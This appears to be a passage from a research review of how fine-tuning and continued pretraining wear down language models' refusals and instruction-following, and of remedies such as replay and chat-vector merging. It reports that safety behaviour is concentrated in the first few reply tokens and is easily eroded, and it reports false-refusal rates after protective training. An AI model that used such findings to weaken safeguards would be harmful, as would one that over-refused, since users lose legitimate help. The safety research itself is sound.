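Safety may suffer simply because developers usually add it before somebody else adapts the model. Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, tested the effect of order by fine-tuning the Llama 2 7B base model on two tasks in succession, then repeating the experiment with the tasks reversed. They paired three ability tasks, on school science and common sense, with three safety tasks. The safety tasks were recognizing toxic statements, answering questions without social bias, and responding gracefully to criticism of an unsafe remark. Every dataset had 2,261 examples. Forgetting was the fall in accuracy on the first task after training on the second:

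forgetting = (accuracy on A after training on A) − (accuracy on A after training on A, then B)

In all nine pairs, the model forgot more when the safety task came first. It lost 43 points on bias after learning the bias task and then the science questions, but one point on science when the order was reversed. Other pairs showed much smaller gaps, and the smallest safety loss was less than one point.

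The losses also varied with the group of people a statement was about. When common-sense training followed the toxicity task, accuracy on statements about the worst-affected group fell by up to ten points more than the average. Accuracy fell most on statements about Muslims with each of the three ability tasks.

Ung and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. If the first round of training ends near a minimum of its loss L, the second round raises that loss by roughly

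ΔL ≈ ½ Δθᵀ H Δθ ≤ ½ ρ(H) ‖Δθ‖²

where Δθ is the change in the weights during the second round, H describes the curvature of the first task's loss, and ρ(H) is the curvature in the steepest direction. A sharp minimum is like a narrow valley, where even a short step sideways leads uphill. Two of the three safety tasks, bias and toxicity, ended in sharper minima than the ability tasks. The third safety task didn't, and the model forgot less of it. The formula also implies that smaller weight changes do less damage, and a lower learning rate in the second round did reduce forgetting.

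Some of the difference may have a simpler explanation. The base model probably knew a good deal of school science before the experiment, so fine-tuning had less to add and later training had less to remove. On one of the common-sense tasks, which has only yes-or-no answers, the model reached just 61% before the second round. Measuring losses as a share of the earlier gains would have accounted for the smaller gains, but Ung and colleagues measured them in raw points. They also deliberately avoided chat models because refusals would have complicated the tests, so their results are about the order of training in general and only indirectly about refusals.

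### Protecting refusals during fine-tuning

If lost refusals are a case of catastrophic forgetting, the standard remedies for forgetting should help. Alssum and colleagues tested this in a setting where a company makes a model safe and a customer then fine-tunes it. They safety-trained base models themselves, using 5,000 harmful requests with refusals and 5,000 harmless requests that sounded dangerous. They then fine-tuned the models on math problems, movie reviews or Python code.

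The table shows the results for Llama 2 7B. The rates of unsafe answers are averages over three sets of harmful requests.

| Method | What it does | Unsafe after math (%) | Unsafe after reviews (%) | Unsafe after code (%) | Math problems solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | No protection | 66.0 | 6.2 | 46.4 | 24.8 |
| EWC | Resists changes to weights that mattered for safety | 44.8 | 1.6 | 8.7 | 23.8 |
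| MagMax | Merges models afterward, keeping the larger change to each weight | 16.0 | 2.2 | 9.3 | 22.8 |
| LwF | Keeps internal representations close to the safe model's | 2.7 | 2.1 | 4.3 | 20.4 |
| A-GEM | Removes the part of an update that would hurt stored safety examples | 0.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 22.6 |
| DER | Replays safety examples along with the safe model's predictions | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 22.0 |
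| Refresh | Replays safety examples, with a brief unlearning step before each update | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 22.0 |

The 66% after math is far above anything that Bach and colleagues saw, perhaps because 10,000 examples provide less safety training than a commercial chat model receives. The low figure for movie reviews is more surprising, because the task is to label a sentence positive or negative, and according to Bach and colleagues such short answers should be among the most harmful to train on. The model may have answered harmful requests with one-word labels too, which a judge would count as safe even though the model hadn't refused.

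The methods that kept some safety examples did best. DER, short for dark experience replay, stores harmful requests together with z, the raw scores that the safe model gave to each possible next token. It adds a penalty to the ordinary loss when the new scores f_θ(x) move away from the old ones:

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + λ · average of ‖f_θ(x) − z‖²

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. EWC, or elastic weight consolidation, needs no stored examples during fine-tuning. It penalizes changes to the weights themselves:

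L(θ) = L_new(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ,safe)²

Here Fᵢ estimates how much weight i mattered for safety. Holding the weights in place with EWC was less effective than reminding the model what to do. With EWC, the model still gave unsafe answers 45% of the time after math training, and on the code task EWC cut the share of programming problems solved from 20.7% to 8.5%.

A small set of stored safety examples could be enough. The main runs stored 250 for 5,000 math problems. In a harder version, where a tenth of the customer's data was harmful, DER kept the rate of unsafe answers at 2.3% with 250 examples and 3.5% with 50.

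Alssum and colleagues measured false refusals in the same harder setting. After math training, the model protected by DER declined 14.4% of harmless questions, compared with 1.3% after ordinary fine-tuning. LwF (learning without forgetting) seems to do much better, at 3.0%, but the paper lists identical unsafe-answer rates for LwF with and without harmful data on all three tasks, which may be a copying error. Some of the apparent false refusals may also be justified. Two of the three sets of supposedly harmless questions come from the OR-Bench benchmark, and *How I Aligned Your Model* found that about a fifth of the OR-Bench prompts it analyzed were harmful.

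## Why does ordinary text undo post-training?

A chat model uses the same weights to continue an article and to answer a request. During post-training, example replies keep pulling those weights toward chat behavior. Continued pretraining on raw text lacks that pull because the text has no assistant turns. News articles don't teach the model to ignore instructions, but a change that makes its replies worse no longer increases the loss. If that change also makes the next article slightly easier to predict, training will favor it.

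### How one token affects another

Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*, give a formula for this side effect. After one training step on a token u, the model's confidence in some other token o changes by roughly

Δ log P(o) ≈ η ∇log P(o) · ∇log P(u)

where η is the learning rate. Each gradient ∇ lists how strongly the token's log-probability depends on each weight. If the two gradients point in similar directions, learning u makes o more likely, and if they point in opposite directions, it makes o less likely. Here u might be a word in a news article and o the first word of a refusal.

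At the model's output, each training step raises the score of the token that actually came next and lowers the score of every other token in proportion to its probability. Suppose an article contains a question followed by a second question. A chat model may have given a high probability to an answer after the first question, so the step makes answering a little less likely. The step also lowers the score of the marker that ends a turn, because that marker never appears in raw text. The decrease is tiny, since the model usually gives the marker a low probability in the middle of an article, but no training example raises the marker's score.

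Ren and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm. In a *collision*, a few training tokens do most of the damage because the model was confident of something else. Their warning sign is a token's "energy":

E = 1 − 2P(u) + Σᵥ P(v)²

The sum covers every token v in the vocabulary. The energy is near 0 if the model assigned almost all probability to the right token and near 2 if it assigned almost all to a wrong one. In *erosion*, many weak conflicts add up. Filtering out updates with extreme energy reduced collisions, while giving the new training answers a separate format reduced erosion.

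Ordinary news probably causes mostly erosion, since few of its words are very surprising. Text that contradicts what the model knows should cause more collisions.

### The skills that suffer most

In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026) trained four chat models on 5,000 synthetic news passages that contradict established facts. They used plain next-token training and one pass through the text. They also tested the base version of each model, so we can calculate what share of the gain from post-training each chat model lost.

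| Chat model | Instruction-following (IFEval) | Math | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63% | 113% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 30% | 65% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25% | 39% | 32% |
| Qwen3 8B | 42% | 15% | 34% |

These losses are in the same range as those in the Samsung experiment, although Samsung's smallest dataset had about 30 times as many articles. The learning rate is one likely reason. Padmanabhan and colleagues chose the rate at which each model learned the most new facts. At a lower rate, Qwen2.5 7B scored 76.7% instead of 65.8% on IFEval, and 36.3% instead of 40.9% on the new facts.

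Post-training had improved instruction-following, math and code far more than the other four abilities tested, which included answering science questions and multistep reasoning. Across the seven tests, larger gains from post-training tended to go with larger drops in score later, with correlations of 0.83, 0.94 and 0.98 in three of the models and 0.56 in Qwen3. Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that training on raw text moves a chat model back toward its base model.

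The most interesting support for this comes from Qwen3. Post-training had lowered its score on a set of difficult reasoning tasks from 56.5% to 47.4%, and the news training raised it to 53.9%. We wouldn't expect training that merely damaged the model to improve its score.

But the return to the base model is only approximate. On MMLU-Pro, where Qwen3's base version also beat its chat version, the news training lowered the chat model's score from 34.7% to 26.9%, moving it further from the base model's. Qwen2.5 7B ended up worse at math than its base model, which is why its share exceeds 100%. The correlations rest on only seven tests per model. Instruction-following, math and code are the three that require written answers, so the type of test may explain part of the pattern, as in the Samsung experiment.

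### A small model of partial loss

A simplified model with two directions in weight space shows how some chat behavior could survive further pretraining even if raw text does nothing to support it. The numbers are invented, so the model is an illustration, not evidence about a real network.

Put the base model at 0 and the chat model at τ, the chat vector. Suppose that in each direction the loss on the new text is a bowl with its lowest point at θ*:

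L(θ) = ½ λ (θ − θ*)²

The curvature λ is the steepness of the bowl. A large λ means that predicting the text well depends heavily on this direction, and a small λ means that it hardly matters. Training moves the weights downhill at a speed equal to the slope:

dθ/dt = −λ (θ − θ*)

The training time t combines the number of steps and the learning rate. Solving the equation from each starting point gives

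trained base model = θ* (1 − exp(−λt))

trained chat model = θ* (1 − exp(−λt)) + τ · exp(−λt)

The trained chat model is therefore the trained base model plus τ · exp(−λt). Both models have learned the same things from the text, but only part of the chat vector remains in the chat model. The table shows how much remains in a steep direction and in a shallow one, and the average of the two if τ is equally large in both.

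| Training time t | Steep direction, λ = 1 | Shallow direction, λ = 0.01 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 99% | 68% |
| 3 | 5% | 97% | 51% |
| 10 | less than 0.1% | 90% | 45% |

At t = 3, training has almost erased the chat vector's component along the steep direction and barely changed its component along the shallow one. A steep direction might affect whether a question is followed by an answer or by another question, which matters in raw text too, while a shallow one might affect only the text after the marker that opens an assistant's turn.

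The model may also explain why the arithmetic route did so well in the Samsung experiment. The new learning is the same in both cases, but adding the full τ to the trained base model restores the part that direct training removes, τ · (1 − exp(−λt)).

This depends on strong assumptions. The bowl must have the same curvature and lowest point whether training starts from the base model or the chat model. That is plausible if post-training moved the weights only slightly, but long reinforcement learning may have moved them to a region with a different shape. The directions must also be independent, and the training must be plain gradient descent in small steps. Most language models are trained with optimizers such as Adam, which rescale the step for each weight and so weaken the link between curvature and speed.

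Even if the weights behaved this way, test scores might not, since losing half of τ doesn't necessarily mean losing half of the gain on IFEval. Under the model, the loss of τ keeps slowing down. The Samsung scores did fall fastest at the start, but they fell slightly faster in the second half of training than in the stretch just before it. That could be chance or a sign that the model is too simple.

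To test the equal-curvature assumption, a team could train a base model and its chat version on identical text, subtract the base model's final weights from the chat model's, and compare the result with the original chat vector. If the assumption holds, the difference should have shrunk most in the directions that matter most for predicting the text, without gaining components in new directions.

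### The elasticity argument

The curvature model assumes the steepness but does not explain it. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) try to explain a language model's pull toward its earlier behavior, which they call *elasticity*, by the large amount of pretraining data.

Ji and colleagues treat a language model as a program for compressing text. A token to which the model assigns probability P can be stored in about −log₂ P bits, so the better a model predicts a text, the fewer bits are needed to store it. They represent each dataset as a tree in which every path is a text and more common texts have more weight. A model of limited size can capture only the upper levels of the tree. For a model trained on several datasets, they average the trees in proportion to dataset size, so a huge pretraining set largely determines the result.

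They then add a small third dataset and ask how the compression of the other two changes. With D₁ for the pretraining data, D₂ for the post-training data and D₃ for the new data, their theorem is

dγ₂/dl = Θ(k · dγ₁/dl), where k = |D₁| / |D₂| and l = |D₃| / |D₂|

Here γ₁ and γ₂ are normalized compression rates, and Θ means "equal up to a constant factor". If pretraining used a thousand times as much data as post-training, new data should disturb the post-training behavior roughly a thousand times as fast as what the model learned in pretraining. Ji and colleagues compare the datasets to two springs joined end to end. The smaller dataset is the weaker spring, so the same pull stretches it much further.

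The theorem is a poor description of continued pretraining. It assumes that the model trains on all three datasets together, whereas continued pretraining uses the new text alone. If training still included the post-training examples, they would help preserve the behavior. The theorem also requires the new data to be much smaller than the post-training data, which may not be true of a billion tokens of news. For mathematical convenience, it assumes that every token is a 0 or a 1 and that the text frequencies in all three datasets follow the same heavy-tailed Pareto distribution.

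The theorem also has a sign problem. The paper defines the normalized rate as a constant minus the ordinary compression rate, so a rise should mean better compression, but the paper interprets a rise as damage. Taken literally, the theorem implies that the new data improves compression of the post-training data. It is safer to treat the argument as a source of predictions than as a proof.

Ji and colleagues tested two of these predictions. The first was that moving a model back toward its base version is easier than moving it forward. They saved three successive versions of a model during fine-tuning, then trained earlier versions on the replies of later ones and the other way around. Going backward gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons across three Llama models and three datasets. Some differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The two directions also used different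 replies as training text, so the loss may have been lower because the earlier versions' replies were easier to predict.

The other prediction was that a model would "rebound" faster the further post-training had moved it. Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of either positive movie reviews or safe replies. They then trained the models on up to 2,000 negative reviews or unsafe replies, respectively. Models that had seen more examples in the first stage scored better at the start of the second, but their scores dropped faster and ended up lower. The scores leveled off after the steep initial drop.

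Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion weights, the larger ones dropped faster. Versions of TinyLlama pretrained on more text, up to 3 trillion tokens, also dropped faster. Ji and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained models on negative reviews first and positive ones second, so the effect isn't limited to good behavior.

These experiments are weaker evidence about raw text than they may seem. Training on negative reviews explicitly teaches the opposite of training on positive ones, so a falling score could reflect new learning instead of a return to pretrained behavior. Larger models may also learn more from each example. Harmon and colleagues found the opposite trend for knowledge in base models, so it is still unclear how size affects chat models trained on ordinary news.

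### The first few tokens of a reply

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that chat models differ from their base models mainly in how they begin a reply to a harmful request, which may explain why safety behavior in particular is fragile.

They measured this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models give the same probabilities to every possible next token and grows as they disagree. For position k in a reply y to a request x, it is

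Dₖ = KL( P_chat(· | x, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁) ‖ P_base(· | x, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁) )

They calculated the divergence between each chat model and its base model along harmful answers to 330 requests. In both Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later on, where the chat model's next-token predictions were close to the base model's. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues describe the same pattern in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*.

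A refusal can depend on so few tokens because the base model can already continue one once it has begun. The Llama 2 chat model began 96% of its replies to the harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When Qi and colleagues made the Llama 2 base model begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 2.1%, and the Gemma base model's rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Post-training could therefore produce most of the refusals by changing little more than how replies begin.

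Small changes in the first token's probabilities therefore matter. Suppose a chat model has a 98% chance of starting a refusal at the first token and otherwise behaves like its base model. If further training lowers that chance to 88%, replies that don't open with a refusal become six times as common, rising from 2% to 12%, and the model does little to correct them in later tokens.

Qi and colleagues found that even harmless fine-tuning can make a chat model less safe. They trained the Llama 2 chat model on dialogue summaries, and its rate of unsafe answers rose from 1.5% to 22.1% in the first ten steps, or 640 examples. After more than 600 steps, the rate had reached only 25.5%. The gradients were largest at the first few tokens of the answers. Qi and colleagues suggest that this is because the chat model was likely to open with a phrase like "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while the training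 answers began directly with the summary. The large updates that corrected this mismatch may also have disrupted the openings of refusals.

To test whether the first tokens were responsible, they added a strong penalty on changes to the first five tokens and a weak one on changes to later tokens. Ordinary training on the summaries led to 23.4% unsafe answers, compared with 3.2% with the penalty, and the quality of the summaries was nearly the same. A weak penalty on every token didn't prevent the loss of safety. Gemma's chat model barely became less safe even without the penalty, perhaps because its learning rate was only a quarter as high.

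Raw text can't do damage in quite this way, because it contains no replies and so no first tokens of a reply to train on. Any harm to refusals has to come indirectly, through weights the model also uses for ordinary text. The finding about depth still matters, because even a small indirect shift could change the opening of a reply. It does less to explain the fall in IFEval scores, because an instruction to write at least 400 words or avoid commas has to influence the whole reply, not just the opening.

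Safety training also doesn't have to be shallow. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that a staged training method suppressed unsafe text much more strongly than standard preference optimization, raising average suppression between the 20th and 100th tokens from 3.3 to 9.0. Qi and colleagues trained a version of Llama 2 to switch back to refusing partway through a harmful answer, and it lost less of its safety during harmless fine-tuning. Neither experiment included continued pretraining on raw text.

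### Overwritten or no longer triggered?

Further training might erase a skill from the weights, or it might leave the skill in place but stop the usual prompts from triggering it. Either would lower the same test scores. Jiang, Li and colleagues argue for the second explanation in *Refine Large Language Model Fine-tuning via Instruction Vector*.

Researchers trained the Llama 2 7B chat model on six tasks in turn and tested it on other material in two forms. In the knowledge form, the model only had to continue a sentence such as "The capital city of Japan is". In the instruction form, it had to choose the number of the right option from a list. After all six tasks, accuracy had fallen by 10.2 points on average in the instruction form but risen by 1.9 in the knowledge form. The model still had the knowledge but had become worse at using it as instructed.

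An *instruction vector* is a pattern of internal activity associated with a particular task. To find it, the researchers gave the model several solved examples and recorded the average output of each attention head, one of the units that make up an attention module. They then gave the model examples with shuffled answers and replaced the output of one head at a time with its recorded average. They kept the ten heads that did most to restore the right answer and added their average outputs together to get the vector. On a common-sense test, adding the vector raised accuracy from 24% to 68% in one setup, and removing it cut accuracy from 52% to zero in another.

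The follow-up, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting*, covered four chat models and stated the idea more formally. In simplified form, the probability of an answer y to a prompt x is

P(y | x) = Σ_f P(f | x) · P(y | x, f)

where f is a task the model can carry out. The first factor is the chance that the prompt triggers the task, and the second is how well the model then performs it. Overwriting would damage the second factor, but the researchers conclude that fine-tuning mainly changes the first.

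Their best evidence comes from changing a model's internal activity without retraining it. In one experiment, adding the vector from the original model raised scores on a sentence-completion test by an average of 7.3 points. In another, subtracting the vector of the newly learned task raised the score from 39.5 to 49.1. But the recovery was incomplete, and the researchers reported the best result from five layers, which makes the method look better than it is. The models had also learned from instructions and answers, not raw text.

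One finding from the follow-up resembles the Samsung model's trouble copying the format of the solved problems in its prompt. After training on a series of classification tasks, the Llama 2 7B chat model lost 10.5 points on the sentence-completion test when it saw only the question. It lost 34.7 points when the prompt included five solved examples, even though examples should make the right task easier to identify.

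In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) examined how a model's weights change when it forgets. They trained a new model on invented biographies of 100,000 people, then taught it to answer questions about them. When they then trained it on 20,000 new people, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps. These steps changed the weights in almost the same directions that had taught the model to answer the old questions, while later steps moved them in quite different directions. The model still retained the facts about the old people, since retraining it on some of them restored correct answers about others. Training had apparently overwritten only the link between question and answer, so one part of a skill can be overwritten while another remains intact but is no longer triggered.

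Another possible explanation is that ordinary text lacks the chat template, since chat behavior may depend on the markers around each turn. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal signs of recognizing harmful content were much clearer at the markers that open the assistant's turn than at the ordinary tokens of a reply. If continued pretraining changes how the model processes those markers, the model might fail to refuse a request that it could still recognize as harmful. But the missing template can't be the whole explanation, because fine-tuning on questions and answers normally uses the template and also weakens refusals.

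A team could separate these explanations by training two copies of a chat model on the same articles, one on the bare text and the other on the text inside the chat template, a format related to the one *IKnow* (2025) uses. The team would then add the original model's instruction vectors to the bare-text copy without changing its weights.

| Main cause | Loss when the text is inside the template | Effect of adding the original vectors |
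|---|---|---|
| Overwriting | About the same | Little recovery |
| A changed trigger | About the same | Large recovery |
| Missing template | Much smaller | Could be either |

The key test is whether the old behavior returns while the weights stay fixed. Recovery after a few training updates is weaker evidence that the behavior survived, because the updates might have taught it again. The template comparison also needs care because putting an article in the assistant's turn directly trains the first tokens of a reply, which work by Qi and colleagues suggests could make refusals less stable. The team would also need vectors for many kinds of instruction, since each vector represents a single task, not instruction-following in general.

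## Can adding the chat vector restore the behavior?

Adding the chat vector restores the behavior in most tests, provided the team still has the original base model and trains it on the new text. It worked well in the news experiment by Jindal and colleagues, but results in new languages are more mixed because the vector can bring back English replies along with the chat behavior.

### Rebuilding a chat model

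The team trains the base model on the new text and then adds the chat vector τ, the difference between the original chat and base weights. A *merge coefficient* α sets how much of the vector to add:

θ_new = θ_continued + α · τ

With α = 0 the result is still a base model, and with α = 1 it includes the whole vector.

This procedure rebuilds a chat model by adding the chat vector τ to a base model that has been trained on raw text. It doesn't repair a chat model that has already had raw-text training, because such a model still contains part of τ and adding all of τ again would overshoot. A team with such a model would have to go back to the base model and repeat the raw-text training there.

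Let δ stand for the change that the new text made to the base model, θ_continued − θ_base. With α = 1, the sum becomes

θ_new = θ_base + δ + τ = θ_chat + δ

So the new model is also the original chat model plus δ, the change learned by training the base model on raw text. Training the chat model directly on raw text produces a different change, which cancels part of τ in the curvature model, while δ leaves τ unchanged. The method could still fail, because δ was learned from the base model and might not suit the chat model.

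The idea comes from *task arithmetic*. In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned models on single tasks and subtracted the original weights from the fine-tuned ones to get a "task vector" for each task. They could reduce a behavior by subtracting its vector from the original model. Fine-tuning GPT-2 Large, an early language model, on toxic comments raised its share of toxic output from 4.8% to 57%. Subtracting that vector from the original model lowered the share to 0.8%, while subtracting a random vector had no such effect. The edited model still predicted ordinary text almost as well as the original.

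Adding task vectors combined skills, though with some interference. An image classifier with two task vectors kept an average of 98.9% of the accuracy of separate specialist models, and one with all eight kept 91.2%.

The closest forerunner of the chat vector is an experiment with product reviews. Ilharco and colleagues wanted a model that could tell positive Yelp reviews from negative ones without any labeled Yelp examples. They took a vector learned from labeled Amazon reviews and added the difference between two vectors learned from raw text:

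τ(Yelp, sentiment) = τ(Amazon, sentiment) + τ(Yelp, raw text) − τ(Amazon, raw text)

With a mid-sized model, this gave 93.0% accuracy, compared with 92.3% for training on Amazon labels alone and 93.4% for training on real Yelp labels. The chat vector method similarly combines a skill learned from one set of examples with raw text from another source, but on a larger scale.

### The first test, in Chinese

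Huang and colleagues trained the Llama 2 13B base model on 3.1 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese, including news, Wikipedia and government reports. They then compared several ways of turning the result into a chat model, some of which used fine-tuning on their 80,000 Chinese examples. The last column is an average over all seven areas of their safety test.

| Route | Answer quality (0–10) | Unsafe answers, insults (%) | Unsafe answers, crime (%) | Unsafe answers, average (%) |
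|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, Chinese text, fine-tuning | 6.13 | 66.0 | 37.5 | 21.4 |
| Chat model, Chinese text, fine-tuning | 6.46 | 13.0 | 14.5 | 7.9 |
| Base model, Chinese text, chat vector | 7.03 | 13.5 | 8.0 | 6.1 |
| Base model, Chinese text, fine-tuning, chat vector | 7.37 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 3.4 |

The fine-tuned base model gave unsafe answers to 66.0% of the insult prompts, and adding the chat vector cut this to 7.5%. The fine-tuning examples had probably taught the model to be helpful but taught it little about when to refuse.

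For a team that already has a chat model, the second and last rows matter more. Training the chat model directly produced worse answers than adding the chat vector (6.46 against 7.37), and more of them were unsafe. But the directly trained model was still far safer than the fine-tuned base model, which means that much of Llama 2's safety training survived both the Chinese text and the fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues don't report the original chat model's results on this test, so it's impossible to say what share survived.

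Their toxicity test gives a cleaner comparison, since it includes a chat model trained only on the raw text. About 4% of that model's continuations were toxic, compared with 1% for the trained base model plus the vector and 8% for the trained base model alone. (The paper's table labels these figures as percentages but prints them as 0.04, 0.01 and 0.08. Judging by the average toxicity scores next to them, they must be fractions.)

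The vector also protected the model's English. In a separate experiment with Llama 2 7B, the original chat model scored 7.91 on English questions. A base model trained and fine-tuned on Chinese scored 1.64, while a trained base model with the chat vector scored 7.04. The model with the vector also scored slightly higher in Chinese, at 6.58 against 6.33.

The evidence that the model kept its knowledge is much weaker. On a Chinese multiple-choice exam, the trained base model scored 25.9% without the vector and 26.9% with it. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so neither model had much measurable knowledge to lose.

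One conversation suggests that the vector can add skills missing from the fine-tuning data, whose 80,000 examples each consisted of a single request and reply. A user asked the models to remember a "lightning bolt". The fine-tuned model with the vector could still recall it later in the conversation, but the chat model trained directly on Chinese could not.

### Replies in the wrong language

The method clearly failed on Chinese-LLaMA 13B, a public model that another team had trained on Chinese text. After Huang and colleagues added the chat vector, the model gave Chinese answers to only 20.9% of the safety prompts. Their own Chinese model did so for only 62.6%, but a Korean model answered all 80 general questions in Korean.

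Halving the vector fixed the language but caused a different problem.

| Version of Chinese-LLaMA 13B | Safety replies in Chinese (%) | Answer quality (0–10) | Unsafe answers, insults (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full vector | 20.9 | 7.07 | 2.5 |
| Half vector | 99.9 | 4.61 | 47.5 |
| Fine-tuning and full vector | 48.1 | 7.86 | 2.0 |
| Fine-tuning and half vector | 100 | 7.89 | 1.5 |

Llama 2's post-training seems to have taught it to refuse harmful requests but also to answer in English, as Li and Lee saw the smaller chat model do. The chat vector contains both behaviors, and α scales them together. Without fine-tuning, there may be no value of α at which the model is safe and also reliably answers in Chinese, though Huang and colleagues tried only two values.

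The half vector did work after fine-tuning, but the model had less room to improve. Without any vector, the fine-tuned model already answered in Chinese every time, and only 5.0% of its answers to insult prompts were unsafe.

### Basque, Welsh and Swahili

Speakers of small languages have the most to gain from this method, because they rarely have enough dialogues for a full round of post-training. In *DIPLomA*, Sarasua, Corral and Saralegi (2025) started with Llama-eus, a version of the Llama 3.1 8B base model further trained on 531 million words of Basque, in a mix of 80% Basque and 20% English. They then added Llama 3.1's full chat vector.

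For comparison, two other models received ordinary instruction tuning on 261,000 machine-translated Basque dialogues, with some English ones mixed in. Native speakers graded the models' replies to 100 everyday instructions and 100 harmful requests, and a professional translator judged the quality of the Basque. GPT-4o graded the English replies. All figures are percentages of replies that passed.

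| Model | Basque instructions | Basque language quality | Basque safety | English instructions | English safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 15 | 37 | 7 | 81 | 94 |
| Chat model, instruction tuning | 45 | 58 | 23 | 77 | 90 |
| Llama-eus, instruction tuning | 42 | 76 | 5 | 63 | 15 |
| Llama-eus, chat vector | 69 | 79 | 55 | 76 | 94 |

Adding the chat vector raised instruction-following in Basque to 69%, from 15% in the original chat model, and safety to 55%, from 7%. Both scores are far higher than those from ordinary instruction tuning. The two Llama-eus models differ most in English safety, where the one with the chat vector scored 94% and the one with ordinary instruction tuning scored 15%. The latter was built from a base model, like the telecom models that Djuhera and colleagues tested, so it had never received the original safety training.

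Safety in Basque still fell well short of safety in English. The original chat model's 7% may make it look more dangerous than it was. The grading instructions allowed a reply to count as "unassessable", so some of the model's failures may have been garbled Basque rather than harmful advice.

Sarasua and colleagues didn't train the chat model directly on the Basque text, so their results can't show how much better adding the vector works than that easier method. Their tests are also small. Each percentage point represents one reply, so the drop from 81% to 76% on English instructions could easily be chance.

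They repeated the experiment with other models and languages. GPT-4o graded the replies in the next table. It agreed with the human graders on about nine replies in ten but scored slightly higher overall, which is why the Basque scores for the 8-billion-parameter model are higher here. Each cell shows the original chat model's score, followed by the score of the further-trained base model with the chat vector added.

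| Model and language | Instructions, new language | Safety, new language | Instructions, English | Safety, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, Basque | 2 → 9 | 1 → 21 | 49 → 45 | 92 → 97 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Basque | 4 → 40 | 4 → 44 | 79 → 70 | 98 → 93 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Basque | 20 → 72 | 14 → 62 | 81 → 76 | 94 → 94 |
| Gemma 2 2B, Basque | 7 → 52 | 20 → 85 | 71 → 66 | 100 → 98 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Welsh | 11 → 73 | 21 → 86 | 81 → 81 | 94 → 95 |
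| Llama 3.1 8B, Swahili | 12 → 61 | 26 → 79 | 81 → 82 | 94 → 95 |

Larger Llama models gained more, and the smallest remained nearly useless in Basque. But Gemma with 2 billion weights did better than Llama with 3 billion, so size isn't the only factor. The Welsh and Swahili results are less certain because the test prompts came from Google Translate and no native speaker checked the grades.

The chat vector couldn't make up for what the base model lost when its training mix contained no English text. When Sarasua and colleagues trained the base model on Basque alone and added the same vector, the model followed Basque instructions about as well as it had with English in the mix (70% instead of 72%), but its score on English instructions fell from 76% to 10%. English safety fell less, from 94% to 72%. The model may have started to answer English prompts in Basque, which would fail most instructions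 but could still pass as a safe refusal. The paper doesn't report the language of the replies, so this is only a guess.

Sarasua and colleagues also tried nine values of α between 0 and 1. Instruction-following was best at 1, but the model predicted unseen Basque dialogues best at 0.6. At 0.6, 88% of its replies were judged to be good Basque, compared with 79% at 1. This trade-off between instruction-following and Basque quality is much milder than the similar one in Chinese.

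### Does the new knowledge survive?

Adding the chat vector would be of little use if it restored good behavior by erasing what the model had newly learned. Fleshman and Van Durme (2024) tested whether this happened in *RE-Adapt*, but the Samsung experiment did not. *GIFT* (2026), a later paper on combining weight differences, credits them and Huang and colleagues with pioneering this way of transferring instruction-following.

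Fleshman and Van Durme trained three models on news from 2020 and asked them questions about it, along with unrelated general questions. They stored the news training in a small adapter similar to LoRA and gave it a coefficient of its own:

θ_new = θ_base + a · δ + α · τ

Setting both a and α to 0.5 worked well across models. The table gives the percentage of replies that contained the exact reference answer.

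| Model | Questions | Original chat model | Chat model trained on news | Base model, half of each change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | News | 19 | 22 | 27 |
| | General | 34 | 22 | 34 |
| Gemma 7B | News | 9 | 18 | 18 |
| | General | 12 | 12 | 17 |
| Mistral 7B | News | 16 | 21 | 22 |
| | General | 22 | 13 | 23 |

The combined models answered questions about the news at least as well as the directly trained ones, and none did worse on general questions than the original chat model. Direct training reduced the number of general questions that Llama 3 and Mistral answered correctly by about a third or more.

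The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the directly trained models had both changes at full strength. Fleshman and Van Durme found that Llama 3 answered general questions better with a weakened chat vector even without any news training, so some of the advantage may come from weaker post-training rather than from training the base model first. Their tests also covered only question answering. Halving the vector made Chinese-LLaMA much less safe, so a team should test refusals before adopting the value of 0.5.

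The news training still helped when the prompt included the relevant article. With the article, Llama 3's chat model answered 58% of the news questions correctly, and the combined model answered 64%. A compressed chat vector, with 19% as many numbers as Llama 3 has weights, worked about as well as the full one.

Cao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ParamΔ for Direct Weight Mixing*, ran a smaller test with larger models. They trained the Llama 3.1 base models on a document about an unfamiliar subject and then added the chat vector. The original chat models correctly answered none of 60 questions about the document, while the new models correctly answered 76.7%. IFEval scores rose slightly, from 71.5% to 73.9% for the model with 8 billion weights and from 87.7% to 90.8% for the one with 70 billion.

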